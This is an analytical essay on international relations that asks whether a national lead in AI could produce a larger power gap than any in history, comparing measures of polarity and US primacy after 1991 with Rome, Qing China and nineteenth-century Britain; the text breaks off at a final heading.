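# Could an AI lead create a power gap larger than any in history, and would peace survive it?

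## What is a sole superpower, and how is a power gap measured?

A power gap is the difference in material capabilities between the strongest state and the others. Material capabilities are the resources a state can draw on, such as output, technology, armed forces and population. Scholars of international relations paid new attention to such gaps after 1991, when the Soviet Union's collapse left the United States without a rival of comparable strength. *American Primacy in Perspective* (Brooks and Wohlforth, 2002) traces a popular name for that situation, the "unipolar moment", to the columnist Charles Krauthammer. More recently, writers on artificial intelligence have argued that whichever country leads in AI could pull further ahead than the United States ever did, through faster economic growth, better weapons or better intelligence. The two groups use different terms, which accounts for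 some of their disagreement.

### Anarchy, great powers and poles

In the technical sense, anarchy means that no government stands above the states. A state under attack therefore has no higher authority to protect it, but it can arm itself or look for allies. Either response is called counterbalancing when its purpose is to check a stronger state. Balance-of-power theory predicts that states will counterbalance when one of them grows too strong.

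A great power is a state strong enough to compete seriously with the strongest state of its time in security and war. Polarity is the number of great powers, or "poles", in the international system. A system with one pole is unipolar, with two bipolar, and with three or more multipolar. But *Polarity in the Context of U.S.-China Competition*, a recent review of the concept, finds hardly any consensus on what polarity means or how to measure it.

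The most widely used definition of a pole comes from Kenneth Waltz, whose *Theory of International Politics* (1979) did most to spread the idea. Ikenberry, Mastanduno and Wohlforth adopt it in *International Relations Theory and the Consequences of Unipolarity*. A pole commands an especially large share of the resources states use to get their way and excels in every component of strength: population and territory, natural resources, economy, military might and institutional competence. By that standard, they report, scholars largely agree that the world had four or more poles before 1945, two by about 1950 and one by the 1990s. A country with the world's best AI laboratories but a middling army would not qualify as a pole.

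### Two definitions of unipolarity

In *The Stability of a Unipolar World*, Wohlforth (1999) calls a system unipolar if one state's capabilities are so great that the rest cannot counterbalance it. If they could, the system is bipolar or multipolar and merely has one unusually strong member. In his definition, a system also stops being unipolar once capabilities are concentrated enough to produce a global empire.

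It is difficult to establish that other states "cannot" counterbalance, because whether they could is harder to see than whether they do. Monteiro (2013), in *Theory of Unipolar Politics*, accepts that China had not mounted a full military challenge to the United States but denies that the size of the gap explains why. He argues that China held back because its nuclear arsenal already guaranteed its survival and because Washington had accommodated its economic growth. If he is right, two decades without counterbalancing are weaker evidence about the gap than they seem.

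Monteiro's definition in *Unrest Assured* is narrower and more military. In his account, a unipolar system consists of separate states, is anarchical, and has a single great power that faces no competition. He considers a state a great power if it can carry on prolonged political and military operations around the globe without help. He counts economic size only as "latent" power, which a government may or may not turn into armed forces. A world can therefore be militarily unipolar but economically multipolar under his definition.

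The choice between the definitions would matter if AI changed economic growth before it changed armies. Suppose China used AI to overtake the American economy by a wide margin while the United States kept its unmatched global forces. Monteiro would still call that world unipolar, but Ikenberry and colleagues would not, because they require preponderance in all the relevant categories. Economic and military power have diverged before. The American economic lead was largest just after the Second World War, which had temporarily depressed every other major economy. Yet Monteiro does not count 1945–49 as unipolar, because the Soviet Union had the stronger conventional forces on the Eurasian landmass.

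Hegemony and empire are separate concepts because they describe political relationships, which the distribution of resources does not determine. For Monteiro, a unipole that could control the external behaviour of all other states would have become a hegemon, and the system would be a hierarchy instead of an anarchy. An empire also abolishes the legal equality of the states within it. He says his theory would no longer apply in either case, which limits how far his conclusions about the United States can be extended to a state with far greater power.

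### Resources and results

"Power" in ordinary speech covers both what a state has and what it gets. Ikenberry and colleagues separate power as material resources from power as influence, and they warn that even a sole superpower may not get the outcomes it prefers. If power simply meant getting one's way, a strong state that lost a small war would count as weak, and nobody could ask why its advantage had failed to help. A power gap is therefore a gap in resources, and what the leader can do with them is a separate question.

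Monteiro makes the same point about the United States, writing that preponderant military power "does not necessarily get states what they want". His classification of other states shows why. Major powers cannot project force as the unipole does, but each has a plausible chance of avoiding defeat if attacked at home. When he wrote, he put all eight other nuclear-armed states in this class, including North Korea. Its economy is tiny beside China's, but he treats the two alike for the purpose of deterring an invasion. Minor powers, which include some rich states such as Japan, lack a plausible chance of avoiding defeat.

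### Transformative AI, AGI and decisive strategic advantage

Transformative AI is AI that changes the economy and society at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did, whatever kind of system causes the change. Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is defined by its abilities, as AI that can do nearly all the cognitive work that people do. Either could arrive without the other, at least for a time. AGI might exist for years before firms and armies reorganised around it, and a collection of narrower systems might transform an economy without any of them being general.

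Authors also define AGI differently. *Could one country outgrow the rest of the world?* (2025), an essay from Forethought, a research organisation that studies the transition to advanced AI, includes the automation of physical labour as well as cognitive work. That is a much stronger assumption than automating cognitive work alone. A country whose AI systems can design a factory but not staff it still depends on human workers, at home or abroad, so an argument about runaway growth that holds if robots can do physical work may fail if they can't.

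In his book *Superintelligence* (2014), the philosopher Nick Bostrom called the far end of the scale a "decisive strategic advantage". An actor has one when its technological and other advantages are, as quoted by Forethought, "sufficient to enable it to achieve complete world domination". This is a threshold that an actor either meets or doesn't, and it isn't defined by shares of output or numbers of ships.

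In an essay written at Convergence Analysis, a group that works on AI risk, Mateusz examines how far this threshold lies from ordinary superiority. He argues that becoming "merely much more powerful" than China would not give the United States a decisive advantage, and he describes what might lie in between. A state might be able to win a war against all its rivals but only with sizeable losses, or it might hold a privileged position in negotiations and still have to compromise. He also points to North Sentinel, an island in the Bay of Bengal whose few inhabitants live with stone-age technology and have met outsiders with violence. Modern states have not managed to impose their will there by morally acceptable means, despite a technological gap wider than any between countries. As Mateusz acknowledges, the example is weakened by the fact that no government has much to gain on the island or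 has tried very hard. It still supports the more modest claim that what a technological lead can achieve depends on what the stronger side wants and what it will do to get it.

Unipolarity thus describes how resources are distributed among states, while decisive strategic advantage describes what one actor could do to all the others. The United States was the only pole after 1991, but eight other countries could still hope to deter an American attack. In principle, a state with a modest share of the world's resources could meet Bostrom's definition of decisive strategic advantage if it alone had a means of disarming everyone else. Whether AI could provide such a means is disputed. A state that used this advantage to the full would also have gone beyond what Wohlforth and Monteiro call unipolarity.

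### Three measures of the gap

A measure of the distance between states can show whether a power gap is growing, but a count of poles can't, because the count stays at one even if the leader's margin doubles or halves. In *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers in the Twenty-first Century* (2016), Brooks and Wohlforth complain that polarity encourages people to argue about whether everything is changing or nothing is. They point out that China had risen into a class by itself, well above Germany, Japan or Russia but still far below the United States, a position that polarity has no term for.

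There are three in common use:

- **Leader against the second state.** Divide the leader's capabilities by those of the runner-up. This suits a contest between two countries.
- **Leader's share of the total.** Divide the leader's capabilities by those of the whole system, the leader included.
- **Leader against all rivals combined.** Divide the leader's capabilities by the sum of its rivals'. This suits the question of whether a coalition could hold the leader in check.

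They can disagree badly. An example is two imaginary systems, one with five states and one with three. Each state's capabilities are given as a percentage of the total.

| Measure | Five states: 40, 20, 15, 15, 10 | Three states: 60, 30, 10 |
|---|---|---|
| Leader against second state | 40 ÷ 20 = 2 | 60 ÷ 30 = 2 |
| Leader's share of the total | 40% | 60% |
| Leader against all rivals combined | 40 ÷ 60 = 0.67 | 60 ÷ 40 = 1.5 |

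The two leaders are equally far ahead of their runners-up, but only the leader of the five-state system can be outweighed by a coalition. There, the second state and the two states with 15 each have 50 together, which is more than the leader has. No pair of states has enough (the strongest pair has 35), so balancing the leader depends largely on whether three governments can agree, trust one another and share the cost. In the three-state system, the other two states have only 40 together, so even an alliance of both would fall short. By Wohlforth's test, the three-state system is the clearer case of unipolarity, though real coalitions also face problems of distance and command that these sums leave out.

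If every other state is a rival, the leader's share and its strength against all rivals combined can be calculated from each other. A leader with a share *s* has a ratio of *s* ÷ (1 − *s*), which passes 1 when the share passes one half. This no longer holds when the leader has allies. If the two states with 15 in the five-state system side with the leader, its share is still 40 per cent, but its rivals have only 30 between them. The ratio rises from 0.67 to 1.33, even without counting the allies' contribution, though no state's material resources have changed. A figure for "all rivals combined" therefore always depends on a political judgement about who the rivals are.

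Which countries are included in the total matters just as much. In the figures that Ikenberry and colleagues give for 2009, American defence spending is 63 per cent of the total for seven major powers but 43 per cent of the world total. By these figures, the United States spent about 1.7 times as much as the other six powers combined but less than the rest of the world combined, although Ikenberry and colleagues write that it probably spent more.

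Governments have also used intermediate measures. Monteiro recounts that British strategists in the late nineteenth century wanted the Royal Navy to match the two next-largest fleets combined. The leader in the five-state system would meet this standard, with 40 against the next two states' 35, but would still be weaker than all its rivals combined.

Some arguments about AI depend on only one measure, a country's share of world output. Forethought models a future in which larger economies grow faster than smaller ones, and asks when a single country could outgrow the rest of the world. In the simplest version of the model, the leader needs more than half of world output. Being twice the size of the runner-up is not enough by itself, because the remaining countries could trade with one another and grow as a bloc.

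Analysts still have to decide what to count. According to Brooks and Wohlforth, the indexes used late in the Cold War failed to show the Soviet Union's decline because they took too little account of technology. Analysts can also reach opposite conclusions from the same indicators. When Brooks and Wohlforth later argued that the world was still unipolar, a reply on the website of the Cato Institute, an American think tank, reexamined their preferred indicators and concluded that unipolarity was already over.

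### Two separate questions

Judging whether AI would produce a larger gap than any in history requires choosing a measure of resources, applying it to the United States after 1991 and to earlier leading states, and estimating what an AI leader might reach on the same measure. Whether peace would survive depends on what governments do when they face such a gap, and cannot be inferred from its size. Wohlforth thought the American lead made the world more peaceful, while Monteiro thought the same lead produced frequent wars.

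They disagree partly about which kind of peace is meant. Monteiro grants that great powers cannot fight each other when there is only one of them. The wars he describes are between the sole superpower and weaker states, or among weaker states. An AI lead might preserve one kind of peace and destroy the other. It might also cause a preventive war before the gap had fully opened, if a rival expected to be helpless later and chose to fight while it still could. The gap that the rival feared might then never open.

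## How far ahead was the United States after 1991?

The American lead was at or near its widest around 2000. In 1999 the United States produced 29.5 per cent of the world's output at market exchange rates, Japan 14 per cent and China 3.4 per cent, according to *Command of the Commons* (Posen 2003). Posen also calculated shares from the 2001 edition of the CIA's *World Factbook*, which uses purchasing power parity, a method that corrects for lower prices in poorer countries. By that method the United States had 23 per cent, China 10 and Japan 7.

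The lead in military spending was much larger. Steil and Walker's *Can US Afford Global Military Supremacy* puts the American share at over 40 per cent of the world total, seven times that of China, the second-largest spender. The paper describes a twenty-year trend starting in 1990, so its figures date from about 2010. The three measures of a power gap give the following results for these figures.

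| Measure | Output, 1999, market exchange rates | Output, about 2000, purchasing power parity | Military spending, about 2010 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leader against second state | 29.5 ÷ 14 = 2.1 (Japan) | 23 ÷ 10 = 2.3 (China) | 7 (China) |
| Leader's share of the total | 29.5% | 23% | over 40% |
| Leader against all others combined | 29.5 ÷ 70.5 = 0.42 | 23 ÷ 77 = 0.30 | over 0.67 |

The American economy was thus about twice the size of the next one and less than half the size of all the others together. It was 8.7 times the size of China's at market exchange rates, but only 2.3 times at purchasing power parity. Posen thinks purchasing power parity exaggerated China's economic and technological capability at the time. It is more accurate than market rates for what a government buys at home, such as soldiers' labor, but less accurate for what it must import.

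The American lead was larger in military research than in research overall. Brooks and Wohlforth reported in 2002 that total American spending on research and development in the late 1990s nearly equalled that of the next seven richest countries combined. On military research alone, the United States spent three times as much as the next six powers combined. Posen's audit of American military power puts the Pentagon's 2003 research budget at $56.8 billion, nearly as much as Germany and France together spent on their entire armed forces. Brooks and Wohlforth expected total American defence spending in 2003 to exceed that of the next 15 to 20 countries combined.

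All this cost only 3.5 per cent of American GDP. The historian Paul Kennedy called it "astonishing" that a country could be the single superpower "on the cheap". The low burden matters for the size of the gap because it left the United States room to spend more if a challenger appeared.

### A lead in every field at once

Not all of these ratios were records. The American economic lead had been larger just after 1945, as Brooks and Wohlforth acknowledge. But in their view, the United States was now the first state to lead in every important field at once. Earlier leaders, in their account, were either great commercial and naval powers or great land powers, so another state always matched or surpassed them in something. In *The Myth of Multipolarity* (2023), they extend the comparison back to the birth of the modern state system in the mid-seventeenth century and find no other case.

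The combination matters because a challenger needs at least one strength to build on. The Soviet Union was much poorer than the United States but could threaten to seize territory in Europe and Asia, and that was enough to sustain a rivalry. After 1991 no state had an equivalent strength. Brooks and Wohlforth observed that China and India had the population but would need at least a generation to become rich, while Japan and Germany were rich but lacked the size. The European Union was both big and rich, but no single government commanded its resources. In 2002 it was struggling to assemble a rapid reaction force of 60,000 for tasks such as peacekeeping, and it still lacked airlift, aerial refuelling and much of the necessary intelligence.

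Geography also made it harder for other states to challenge the United States. China, Russia, Japan and Germany are near one another or near other strong states, so any of them that armed against the United States would first have frightened its neighbours. The United States has oceans on two sides and weak, friendly countries on the other two.

"Every field" needs qualifying because it leaves out the number of soldiers, in which leading states have usually trailed. In the political scientist Jennifer Lind's data for 1820 to 1990, the median great power had 1.75 times as many military personnel as the leader. Numbers arguably count for less against an enemy with precision weapons, and Brooks and Wohlforth do stress quality over quantity. But the claim is then about every field that matters in modern war, and deciding which fields matter takes judgement as well as measurement.

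Monteiro quotes Wohlforth's 1999 forecast that no state was likely to be able to challenge the United States "in any of the underlying elements of power" for many decades.

### Command of the commons

Posen called the American military lead "command of the commons", by analogy with command of the sea. The commons are the sea and space, which belong to no state, and the air above about 15,000 feet, which legally belongs to the countries below, though few of them could keep American warplanes out.

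Command in this sense means that the United States got vastly more military use out of these areas than anyone else and could credibly threaten to shut others out. It also means that a challenger who fought for them would lose and be unable to try again for a very long time. Other countries could still use these areas in peacetime.

Posen counted 54 American nuclear attack submarines against perhaps 20 to 30 Russian ones. Only three other countries could build such submarines, and China could barely do so. The United States had 12 aircraft carriers, nine of them nuclear-powered, and France had the only other nuclear-powered carrier. The United States also operated about 100 military and 150 commercial satellites in 2001, nearly half of all active satellites. Specialised American aircraft jammed or destroyed an enemy's radars and missiles so that bombers could fly above the reach of cheap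 anti-aircraft guns and shoulder-fired missiles.

Each of these made the others more useful. Satellites and reconnaissance aircraft found a target far inland, strike aircraft reached it, and precision-guided bombs hit it. Ground forces then met a weakened enemy, knowing their own position and able to call in firepower. Britain's navy also commanded the sea in the nineteenth century, but its guns reached only a short way past the coast.

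Time and organisation were probably greater barriers to copying this than money, though the equipment was expensive. A new American attack submarine cost more than $2 billion and a large carrier about $5 billion. The satellites of the Global Positioning System, which the American military built and could electronically deny to an enemy, had cost $4.2 billion in 1979 prices. Several countries could have afforded some of these things. But Brooks and Wohlforth (2016), in *The Once and Future Superpower*, point out that a military aircraft took about five years to develop in the 1960s, about ten by the 1990s, and 15 to 20 for the most advanced fighters when they wrote. At that pace, a country that began such a fighter in 2016 would get it between 2031 and 2036, by which time the leader would have advanced further.

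Spies could not simply steal the necessary skill either. Brooks and Wohlforth argue that organisations learn to manage giant weapons projects by doing the work, so stolen blueprints are of limited help. Their example is China's failure to mass-produce high-performance aircraft engines despite immense spending. They add that China had only just become able to build nuclear attack submarines as quiet as those the US Navy commissioned in the 1950s. Both points make the lead look durable, though a technology that greatly shortened design and testing would make it easier to catch up.

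Other countries also had less reason to build forces like America's. The United States had built them out of fear of the Soviet Union, and Brooks and Wohlforth doubt that American policy, however aggravating, frightened China as much. Some of the gap therefore reflected how much other governments chose to spend, which can change faster than their capabilities.

### The limits of the lead

Nuclear weapons were the clearest limit on the American lead. Brooks and Wohlforth wrote in 2002 that the United States had "overwhelming nuclear superiority". But Russia had inherited the Soviet arsenal, and a state with more and better warheads can still lose its cities if some of its opponent's warheads survive. Posen's "command of the commons" is a claim about conventional war, because he deliberately left weapons of mass destruction out of his analysis. He remarked that they mainly raise the costs and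 risks of a hegemonic policy.

Rich allies added to American strength, but the United States did not control them. Posen notes that it spent more than virtually all the other major military powers combined, and that most of those powers were its allies. He counts Japan, South Korea and several Persian Gulf countries among the allies, and finds that together they surpassed American capability only in ground power. Counting them on the American side would make the gap far wider than in the table above, but allies decide case by case whether to help. Turkey, a NATO member, refused to let American forces invade Iraq from its territory in 2003.

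That refusal also shows that American forces far from home depended on other countries' ports and airfields. The United States had military installations in about three dozen foreign countries and territories, and stored equipment for some ten brigades on land and on ships around the world. In 2003 it had access to enough other bases to invade without Turkey. Even so, Washington had to negotiate after September 2001 for the use of former Soviet air bases in Central Asia.

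The last limit Posen described was in "contested zones", areas where weaker opponents could still fight American forces with some hope of success. He did not expect the United States to gain command there in the near or medium term. Satellites were also an inviting target. He thought an enemy could damage those in low orbit but would lose the fight that followed, since the United States could replace them with tougher ones at roughly double the cost per satellite.

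### Is the United States still alone at the top?

China's growth has since divided scholars over whether the lead survives. In their 2016 article on the rise and fall of great powers, Brooks and Wohlforth give three reasons China should take longer to catch up than earlier challengers did. China started further behind the leader in technology. It must also overcome a larger military advantage than they faced. Finally, turning wealth into modern forces has become harder, so China is unlikely to repeat what Germany did in the 1930s, when it went from defeated and disarmed to conquering other countries within a decade.

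Much of their evidence, in *The Once and Future Superpower*, concerns technology:

| Indicator | United States | China |
|---|---|---|
| Receipts for use of intellectual property, 2013 | $128 billion | under $1 billion |
| Patents held in the United States, Europe and Japan alike, 2012 | nearly 14,000 | under 2,000 |
| Science Nobel Prizes since 1990, by place of research | 114 | 2 |
| "Inclusive wealth" (buildings and machines, skills and health, natural resources) | $144 trillion | $32 trillion |

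The United States spent $79 billion on military research in 2012, which they estimated was more than 13 times what China spent. They called China "an emerging potential superpower" and expected it to stay in its intermediate position for a long time.

In 2023, *The Myth of Multipolarity* still placed the United States "safely above China and far, far above every other country". In a reply on the website of CISSM, a security studies centre in Maryland, Joshua Shifrinson summarises its case in three claims: only the United States and China are plausible great powers; China's technological lag keeps it from being a peer; and other states are not seriously balancing against Washington.

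Shifrinson objects that great powers have never had to be equals. Austria-Hungary, imperial Japan and the Soviet Union were all much weaker than the strongest state of their day, yet historians treat them as poles because other governments had to reckon with them in peace and war. He argues that a state's technology similarly needs only to be "good enough", provided it has enough equipment, since Russia was backward by the standards of 1914 but still central to European politics. He also thinks that whether balancing exists matters more than how intense it is. American officials complain that even with a defence budget approaching $1 trillion they cannot meet commitments in Asia, Europe and the Middle East at once, and they are enlisting India and Japan against China.

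His argument about technology seems stronger than his argument about balancing. Even a sole superpower might court allies and argue over its budget, especially if it wanted to keep a rising state from catching up. Washington's behaviour shows that it takes China seriously, but Brooks and Wohlforth do not deny that.

### Lind's thresholds

*Back to Bipolarity* (Lind 2024) tries to determine how strong a state must be to count as a great power. Lind starts with the states that historians and political scientists already accept as great powers between 1820 and 1990, and names a leader for each period, first Britain and then the United States. For each decade, she divides every great power's resources by the leader's, which gives 76 comparisons of economic strength and 92 of military strength. She calls the middle half of the results the "normal range" and uses its lower end as the threshold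 for a great power.

She then checks whether each indicator separates the states on the list from the others. Total GDP, military spending and military personnel all do, as does GDP multiplied by GDP per head, which is meant to capture both size and sophistication. GDP per head alone does not, because many small rich countries score well on it. The figures below are percentages of the leading state's level.

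| Indicator | Normal range, 1820–1990 | Median | China, 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GDP (purchasing power parity) | 17–45 | 27 | 130 |
| GDP × GDP per head | 8–28 | 15 | 36 |
| Military spending | 23–105 | 48 | 32 |
| Military personnel | 88–267 | 175 | 153 |

Only the United States and China are above the threshold on all four measures. Japan and Germany have large enough economies but spend only 5 and 7 per cent as much as the United States on their forces. India and Russia also fall short on military spending. Lind therefore calls the world bipolar. Shifrinson agrees with her that unipolarity is over, but gives India and Japan extra credit for geography and for actual or potential nuclear weapons, and leaves open whether the world is bipolar or multipolar.

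Lind's table also partly supports the opposing view. China's economic scores are far above those of a typical great power, but its military scores are below the median. Dividing 36 by 130 puts China's GDP per head at about 28 per cent of the American level, below the normal range for great powers (38 to 70 per cent). Lind answers that a national average hides the most advanced regions, such as Beijing and Shanghai, where some 50 million people live and incomes are far higher.

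Her thresholds are less definite than they look. She defines the normal range as the middle half of the results, so a quarter of them always fall below it. China is on the list of great powers for 1950 to 1990, yet its combined score in 1990 was 2 per cent, well under the threshold of 8. The list also includes Austria and Italy alongside Germany and the Soviet Union, so a state near the threshold might be able to enter a contest without much hope of winning it.

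Brooks and Wohlforth object more generally that measures that work for both 1820 and 2020 are bound to miss changes in what makes a state strong. If wealth is harder to turn into weapons than it used to be, the old thresholds are too low. Lind replies that states still pay for advanced weapons out of their economies, whatever the weapons are. That is true, but it does not address the delay between having the wealth and having the weapons. Better evidence for her view is that China has since built stealth fighters, the largest satellite constellation after the American one, and missiles that can strike precisely across Asia. She judges that the United States would now have great difficulty projecting effective force into East Asia during a war.

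The 2016 figures on technology are also out of date, some of them badly. Brooks and Wohlforth reported that American researchers produced almost half of the most cited scientific articles, more than eight times China's share. A 2023 report by the Australian Strategic Policy Institute, which Lind cites, found that China led high-impact research in most of the critical technologies it covered. The two counts cover different fields, but the change is too large to dismiss.

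The two sides are partly answering different questions. Brooks and Wohlforth ask whether any other state can do what the United States does around the globe, and the evidence from both sides indicates that none can. Lind asks whether any other state can sustain a serious competition with the United States, and China evidently can. If a great power is defined by its ability to compete, Lind's test is more relevant, and the period in which the United States had no such competitor appears to be over. The US lead in forces that can operate anywhere has shrunk much less than its lead in output.

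### What a lead of two or three to one achieves

Lind's most useful finding for judging any future lead is that the Soviet Union competed with the United States worldwide for four decades, although its GDP peaked at about 44 per cent of the American level, a US lead of 2.3 to 1. (Elsewhere in the article she gives 37 per cent, or 2.7 to 1, but that is also her figure for peak Soviet GDP per head, so it may be a slip.) The Soviet Union did this partly by spending 12 to 14 per cent of its GDP on defence, and partly by not trying to match American forces everywhere. It kept a large army suited to its own region and competed further afield through propaganda and through economic and military aid to communist leaders. It was not exceptionally weak for a great power, since the median in Lind's data corresponds to a lead of 3.7 to 1 in GDP.

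At purchasing power parity, the American lead over the second-largest economy around 2000 was also 2.3 to 1, so the size of the lead cannot explain why great-power rivalry faded after 1991. By that measure, the second-largest economy was China. Its weapons were mostly decades old, and in the 1990s it had spent less than a twentieth as much as the United States on technological development. At market exchange rates, the second-largest economy was Japan, an American ally. No state any longer combined a large economy with the forces and the will to use it against the United States.

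Another great power can emerge quickly. On Lind's combined measure, China went from 2 per cent of the American level in 1990 to the great-power threshold of 8 per cent in twelve years, and Japan rose from 6 to 21 per cent between 1960 and 1970. China now spends an estimated 1.7 to 2 per cent of its GDP on defence. If it doubled that share and American spending stayed the same, its military budget would rise from 32 to 64 per cent of the American one. A country that used AI to reach two or three times its rival's output, and gained nothing else, would be roughly where the United States was during the Cold War.

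## Were earlier powers further ahead of their rivals?

Several earlier powers exceeded the American lead of the 1990s on at least one measure, though probably none did so on every measure. Qing China had a larger share of world output, and so did the United States in 1945. Britain in the mid-nineteenth century led in industry and at sea with a surprisingly small economy. Rome under its first emperors had no equal within reach, but there was an empire of about the same size in China.

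Most such comparisons go back to Angus Maddison, a British economist who estimated population and output for most of the world from the year 1 onwards. His last full account, *Contours of the World Economy* (2007), measures output in 1990 dollars corrected for purchasing power. He had few production statistics for the centuries before 1820, so he usually multiplied an estimate of population by a rough figure for income per head. He took $400 a year as bare subsistence and put most early societies only a little above it, so a state's share of world output in his early figures is close to its share of world population. Gregory Clark, an economic historian, dismissed the pre-1820 numbers as fictions. Maddison's figures are probably good enough to distinguish a state with a third of the world's output from one with a tenth, but not to rank two ancient empires a few percentage points apart.

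### Rome and its neighbours

Maddison estimated that the Roman Empire had 44 million people and 24 per cent of world output in AD 14. He estimated that Han China had about 60 million people and 25 per cent of output. Rome may have grown well beyond this later. *The Size of the Economy and the Distribution of Income in the Roman Empire* (Scheidel and Friesen, 2009) uses a population of about 70 million for the middle of the second century.

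Han China hardly mattered to Rome, though. They traded through intermediaries, but neither had to prepare for war with the other. *The Balance of Power in World History* (Kaufman, Little and Wohlforth, 2007) treats a group of states as a system only if each has to take the others' behaviour into account. Rome's system was the Mediterranean and its surroundings, and its one large organised rival there was Parthia, which ruled Mesopotamia and Iran. If Parthia and the peoples on Rome's northern frontier had a combined population of 15 million, which is a guess, Rome had about three-quarters of its system's population.

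Augustus kept 25 to 28 legions, which with auxiliary troops came to perhaps 250,000 to 300,000 professional soldiers. No neighbour had a comparable standing force. But Roman equipment was not much better than the enemy's, and Rome repeatedly failed at the edges of its empire. Parthian horse archers destroyed a Roman army at Carrhae in 53 BC, German tribes wiped out three legions in AD 9, and the emperor Hadrian gave up Mesopotamia almost as soon as his predecessor Trajan had conquered it.

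### Qing China

China gained its economic lead during the eighteenth century. In Maddison's figures, it had 22 per cent of world output in 1700, slightly less than India, most of which the Mughal emperors then ruled. By 1820 China's population had grown from 138 million to 381 million, and its share of output had risen to 33 per cent. The Mughal empire had broken up by then, and the next-largest economies under a single government were Russia and Britain, with about 5 per cent each. China therefore led the second state by 6 to 1. The ratio falls to 1.5 to 1 if all of India is counted with Britain, though the East India Company did not yet rule all of it.

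Later research has changed the estimate for 1700 more than the estimate for the peak. Maddison assumed that Chinese income per head stayed at $600. *China, Europe, and the Great Divergence*, by Stephen Broadberry, Hanhui Guan and David Li (2018), puts it at roughly $1,100 in 1700 and $600 in 1800. If the rest of Maddison's table, including population, stayed the same, the higher figure would raise China's share in 1700 from 22 per cent to about a third. Since the estimate for the best-documented large state in Asia can change this much, the figures for Rome must be very uncertain too.

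The Qing had no serious competitor in East Asia. In 1820 China had 11 times Japan's output and nearly nine-tenths of the combined population of China, Japan, Korea and Vietnam. Qing armies destroyed the Dzungar khanate, the last great nomadic power of Inner Asia, in the 1750s. But Burma repelled Qing invasions in the 1760s, and a Vietnamese army drove out an invading Qing army in 1789.

### Regional leads and a global one

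These ratios are not directly comparable with the American lead of 2.3 to 1 around 2000. A regional leader has to defeat only its neighbours, mostly over land or across an enclosed sea, while a global leader has to supply forces across oceans and its potential rivals include every strong state on earth. Rome probably outweighed Parthia by more than the United States outweighed China in 2000, but it could not have sent a legion to the Han capital. A share of the total also means something different for a regional power. Rome had about a quarter of the world total but most of the total within its own system, whereas the American system is the whole world.

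A regional lead can also end when a stronger state arrives from outside. The historian Ludwig Dehio, whom Kaufman and colleagues discuss, thought that Europe preserved its balance of power because new states from its margins, above all Russia and the United States, kept entering the contest. A global system has no margins for new states to come from, so if one country outgrew all the others today, the others would have to check it with their own resources.

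### How often did other states restore the balance?

If balance-of-power theory is right, leads like Rome's should seldom develop, but most of the evidence for the theory came from modern Europe. In *Testing Balance of Power Theory in World History*, Wohlforth, Little and colleagues (2007) tested the theory on eight older or non-European systems of states, and repeatedly found that one state had come to dominate. The cases run from Assyria in the ninth century BC to East Asia in the nineteenth century AD, and include Rome, ancient India and the Chinese states that the kingdom of Qin conquered in the third century BC.

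Threatened states sometimes armed, formed alliances or copied the leader's methods. But each had reason to leave the effort to others, or to join the rising state for a share of the spoils. Some could not tell which rival was more dangerous and sided with one that later ruled them. When rulers tried to copy a stronger state's institutions, powerful subjects who stood to lose resisted. According to Wohlforth and colleagues, domination is likely when the rising state can govern conquered land well enough to gain strength from it and no new power enters from outside.

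Eight counterexamples are enough to refute a universal law, but they can't show how often power is balanced, because a different choice of cases might have given a different proportion. In *The Balance of Power in the Balance*, Nexon (2009) reviews four books on the subject and also finds strong reasons not to treat balance as the normal condition. By contrast, in *Lost in transition*, Lebow and Valentino (2009) find that the European and international systems almost never had a hegemon, meaning a state that could order the system for a long time at the expense of the other major powers.

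These findings are more compatible than they look. Modern Europe may be unusual. Lebow and Valentino also set a higher bar for hegemony than Kaufman and colleagues, who count any effective control over another state's foreign policy and then ask how much of the system it covers. Still, the older cases are evidence against assuming that rivals will always combine in time.

### The First Opium War

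A country could have a much larger economy than its rival and still lose a war to it. Britain defeated China in the First Opium War of 1839–42, though on Maddison's figures for 1820 the British economy was about a sixth the size of China's.

Britain sent warships and about 4,000 soldiers to China in 1840, and had some 10,000 there by 1842. The Qing army numbered around 800,000 on paper, but most served in scattered garrisons and did police work. Many fought with matchlock muskets, bows or spears. The British also had the *Nemesis*, an iron steamship that could enter shallow rivers and tow sailing warships against wind and current. Daniel Headrick, in *The Tools of Empire* (1981), credits such steamers with letting Britain carry a naval war inland.

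In July 1842 the British took Zhenjiang, where the Grand Canal meets the Yangtze, and cut the route that carried southern grain to Beijing. The Qing made peace within weeks. They ceded Hong Kong, opened five ports and agreed to pay 21 million silver dollars. Fewer than a hundred British soldiers and sailors had died in combat, though disease killed many more.

China's size was of little use because the Qing could not turn it into modern ships and guns, or even gather their troops where the British landed. Machinery was only part of Britain's advantage, since most of its fleet still moved by sail and good drill counted for a lot. Britain's aims were also limited. It wanted ports, money and trade, which it could force China to grant by blocking a canal. It did not try to govern China's nearly 400 million people, which would have taken a different kind of force.

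### Britain's small share of world output

Maddison estimates that Britain produced 3 per cent of world output in 1700, 5 per cent in 1820 and 9 per cent in 1870. Its economy grew by about 2 per cent a year between 1820 and 1870, while the world's grew by 0.9 per cent. Its share of world manufacturing rose much more steeply, from 2 per cent in 1750 to 20 per cent in 1860, while China's fell from 33 per cent to 20, according to 1982 estimates by the economic historian Paul Bairoch. Britain was even further ahead in the newest industries, and produced 53 per cent of the world's iron and half of its coal in 1860, according to Paul Kennedy's *The Rise and Fall of the Great Powers* (1987).

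The White House's *Artificial Intelligence and the Great Divergence* treats the original Great Divergence of this period, when industrialising countries began to grow faster than the rest of the world, as a possible precedent for AI. The precedent is better evidence for a gap between groups of countries than for a lasting lead by one of them. By Brooks and Wohlforth's figures, Britain had 24 per cent of the combined output of six leading powers in the early 1870s, but the United States already had as much, and Russia and Germany were close behind.

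Britain did not lead in overall military strength either. Brooks and Wohlforth note that France and Russia each spent more than Britain on their forces even at the height of British power. In Kennedy's figures for 1860, Britain had 347,000 military personnel, France 608,000 and Russia 862,000.

The economic historian Patrick O'Brien concludes that British hegemony is a myth and that "primacy" would be a better word. He grants that by 1815 Britain had the largest navy in the world and the most extensive Western empire since Rome. He attributes this largely to taxes and loans. Between 1688 and 1815, British spending on the army and navy rose fifteenfold in real terms while the economy tripled, and rivals with weaker tax systems could not keep up. He adds that when the victors over Napoleon met at Vienna in 1814–15, no European state looked to Britain to lead the world. The other states meant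 to rebuild their own economies and forces, partly to keep Britain in check.

His case is persuasive for Europe but weaker for Asia, where Britain ruled India and imposed a treaty on China. Counting India as part of the British economy raises Britain's share in 1870 from 9 per cent to 21, though the British government could not tax or conscript Indians as it did its own citizens.

### Did the United States make half the world's output in 1945?

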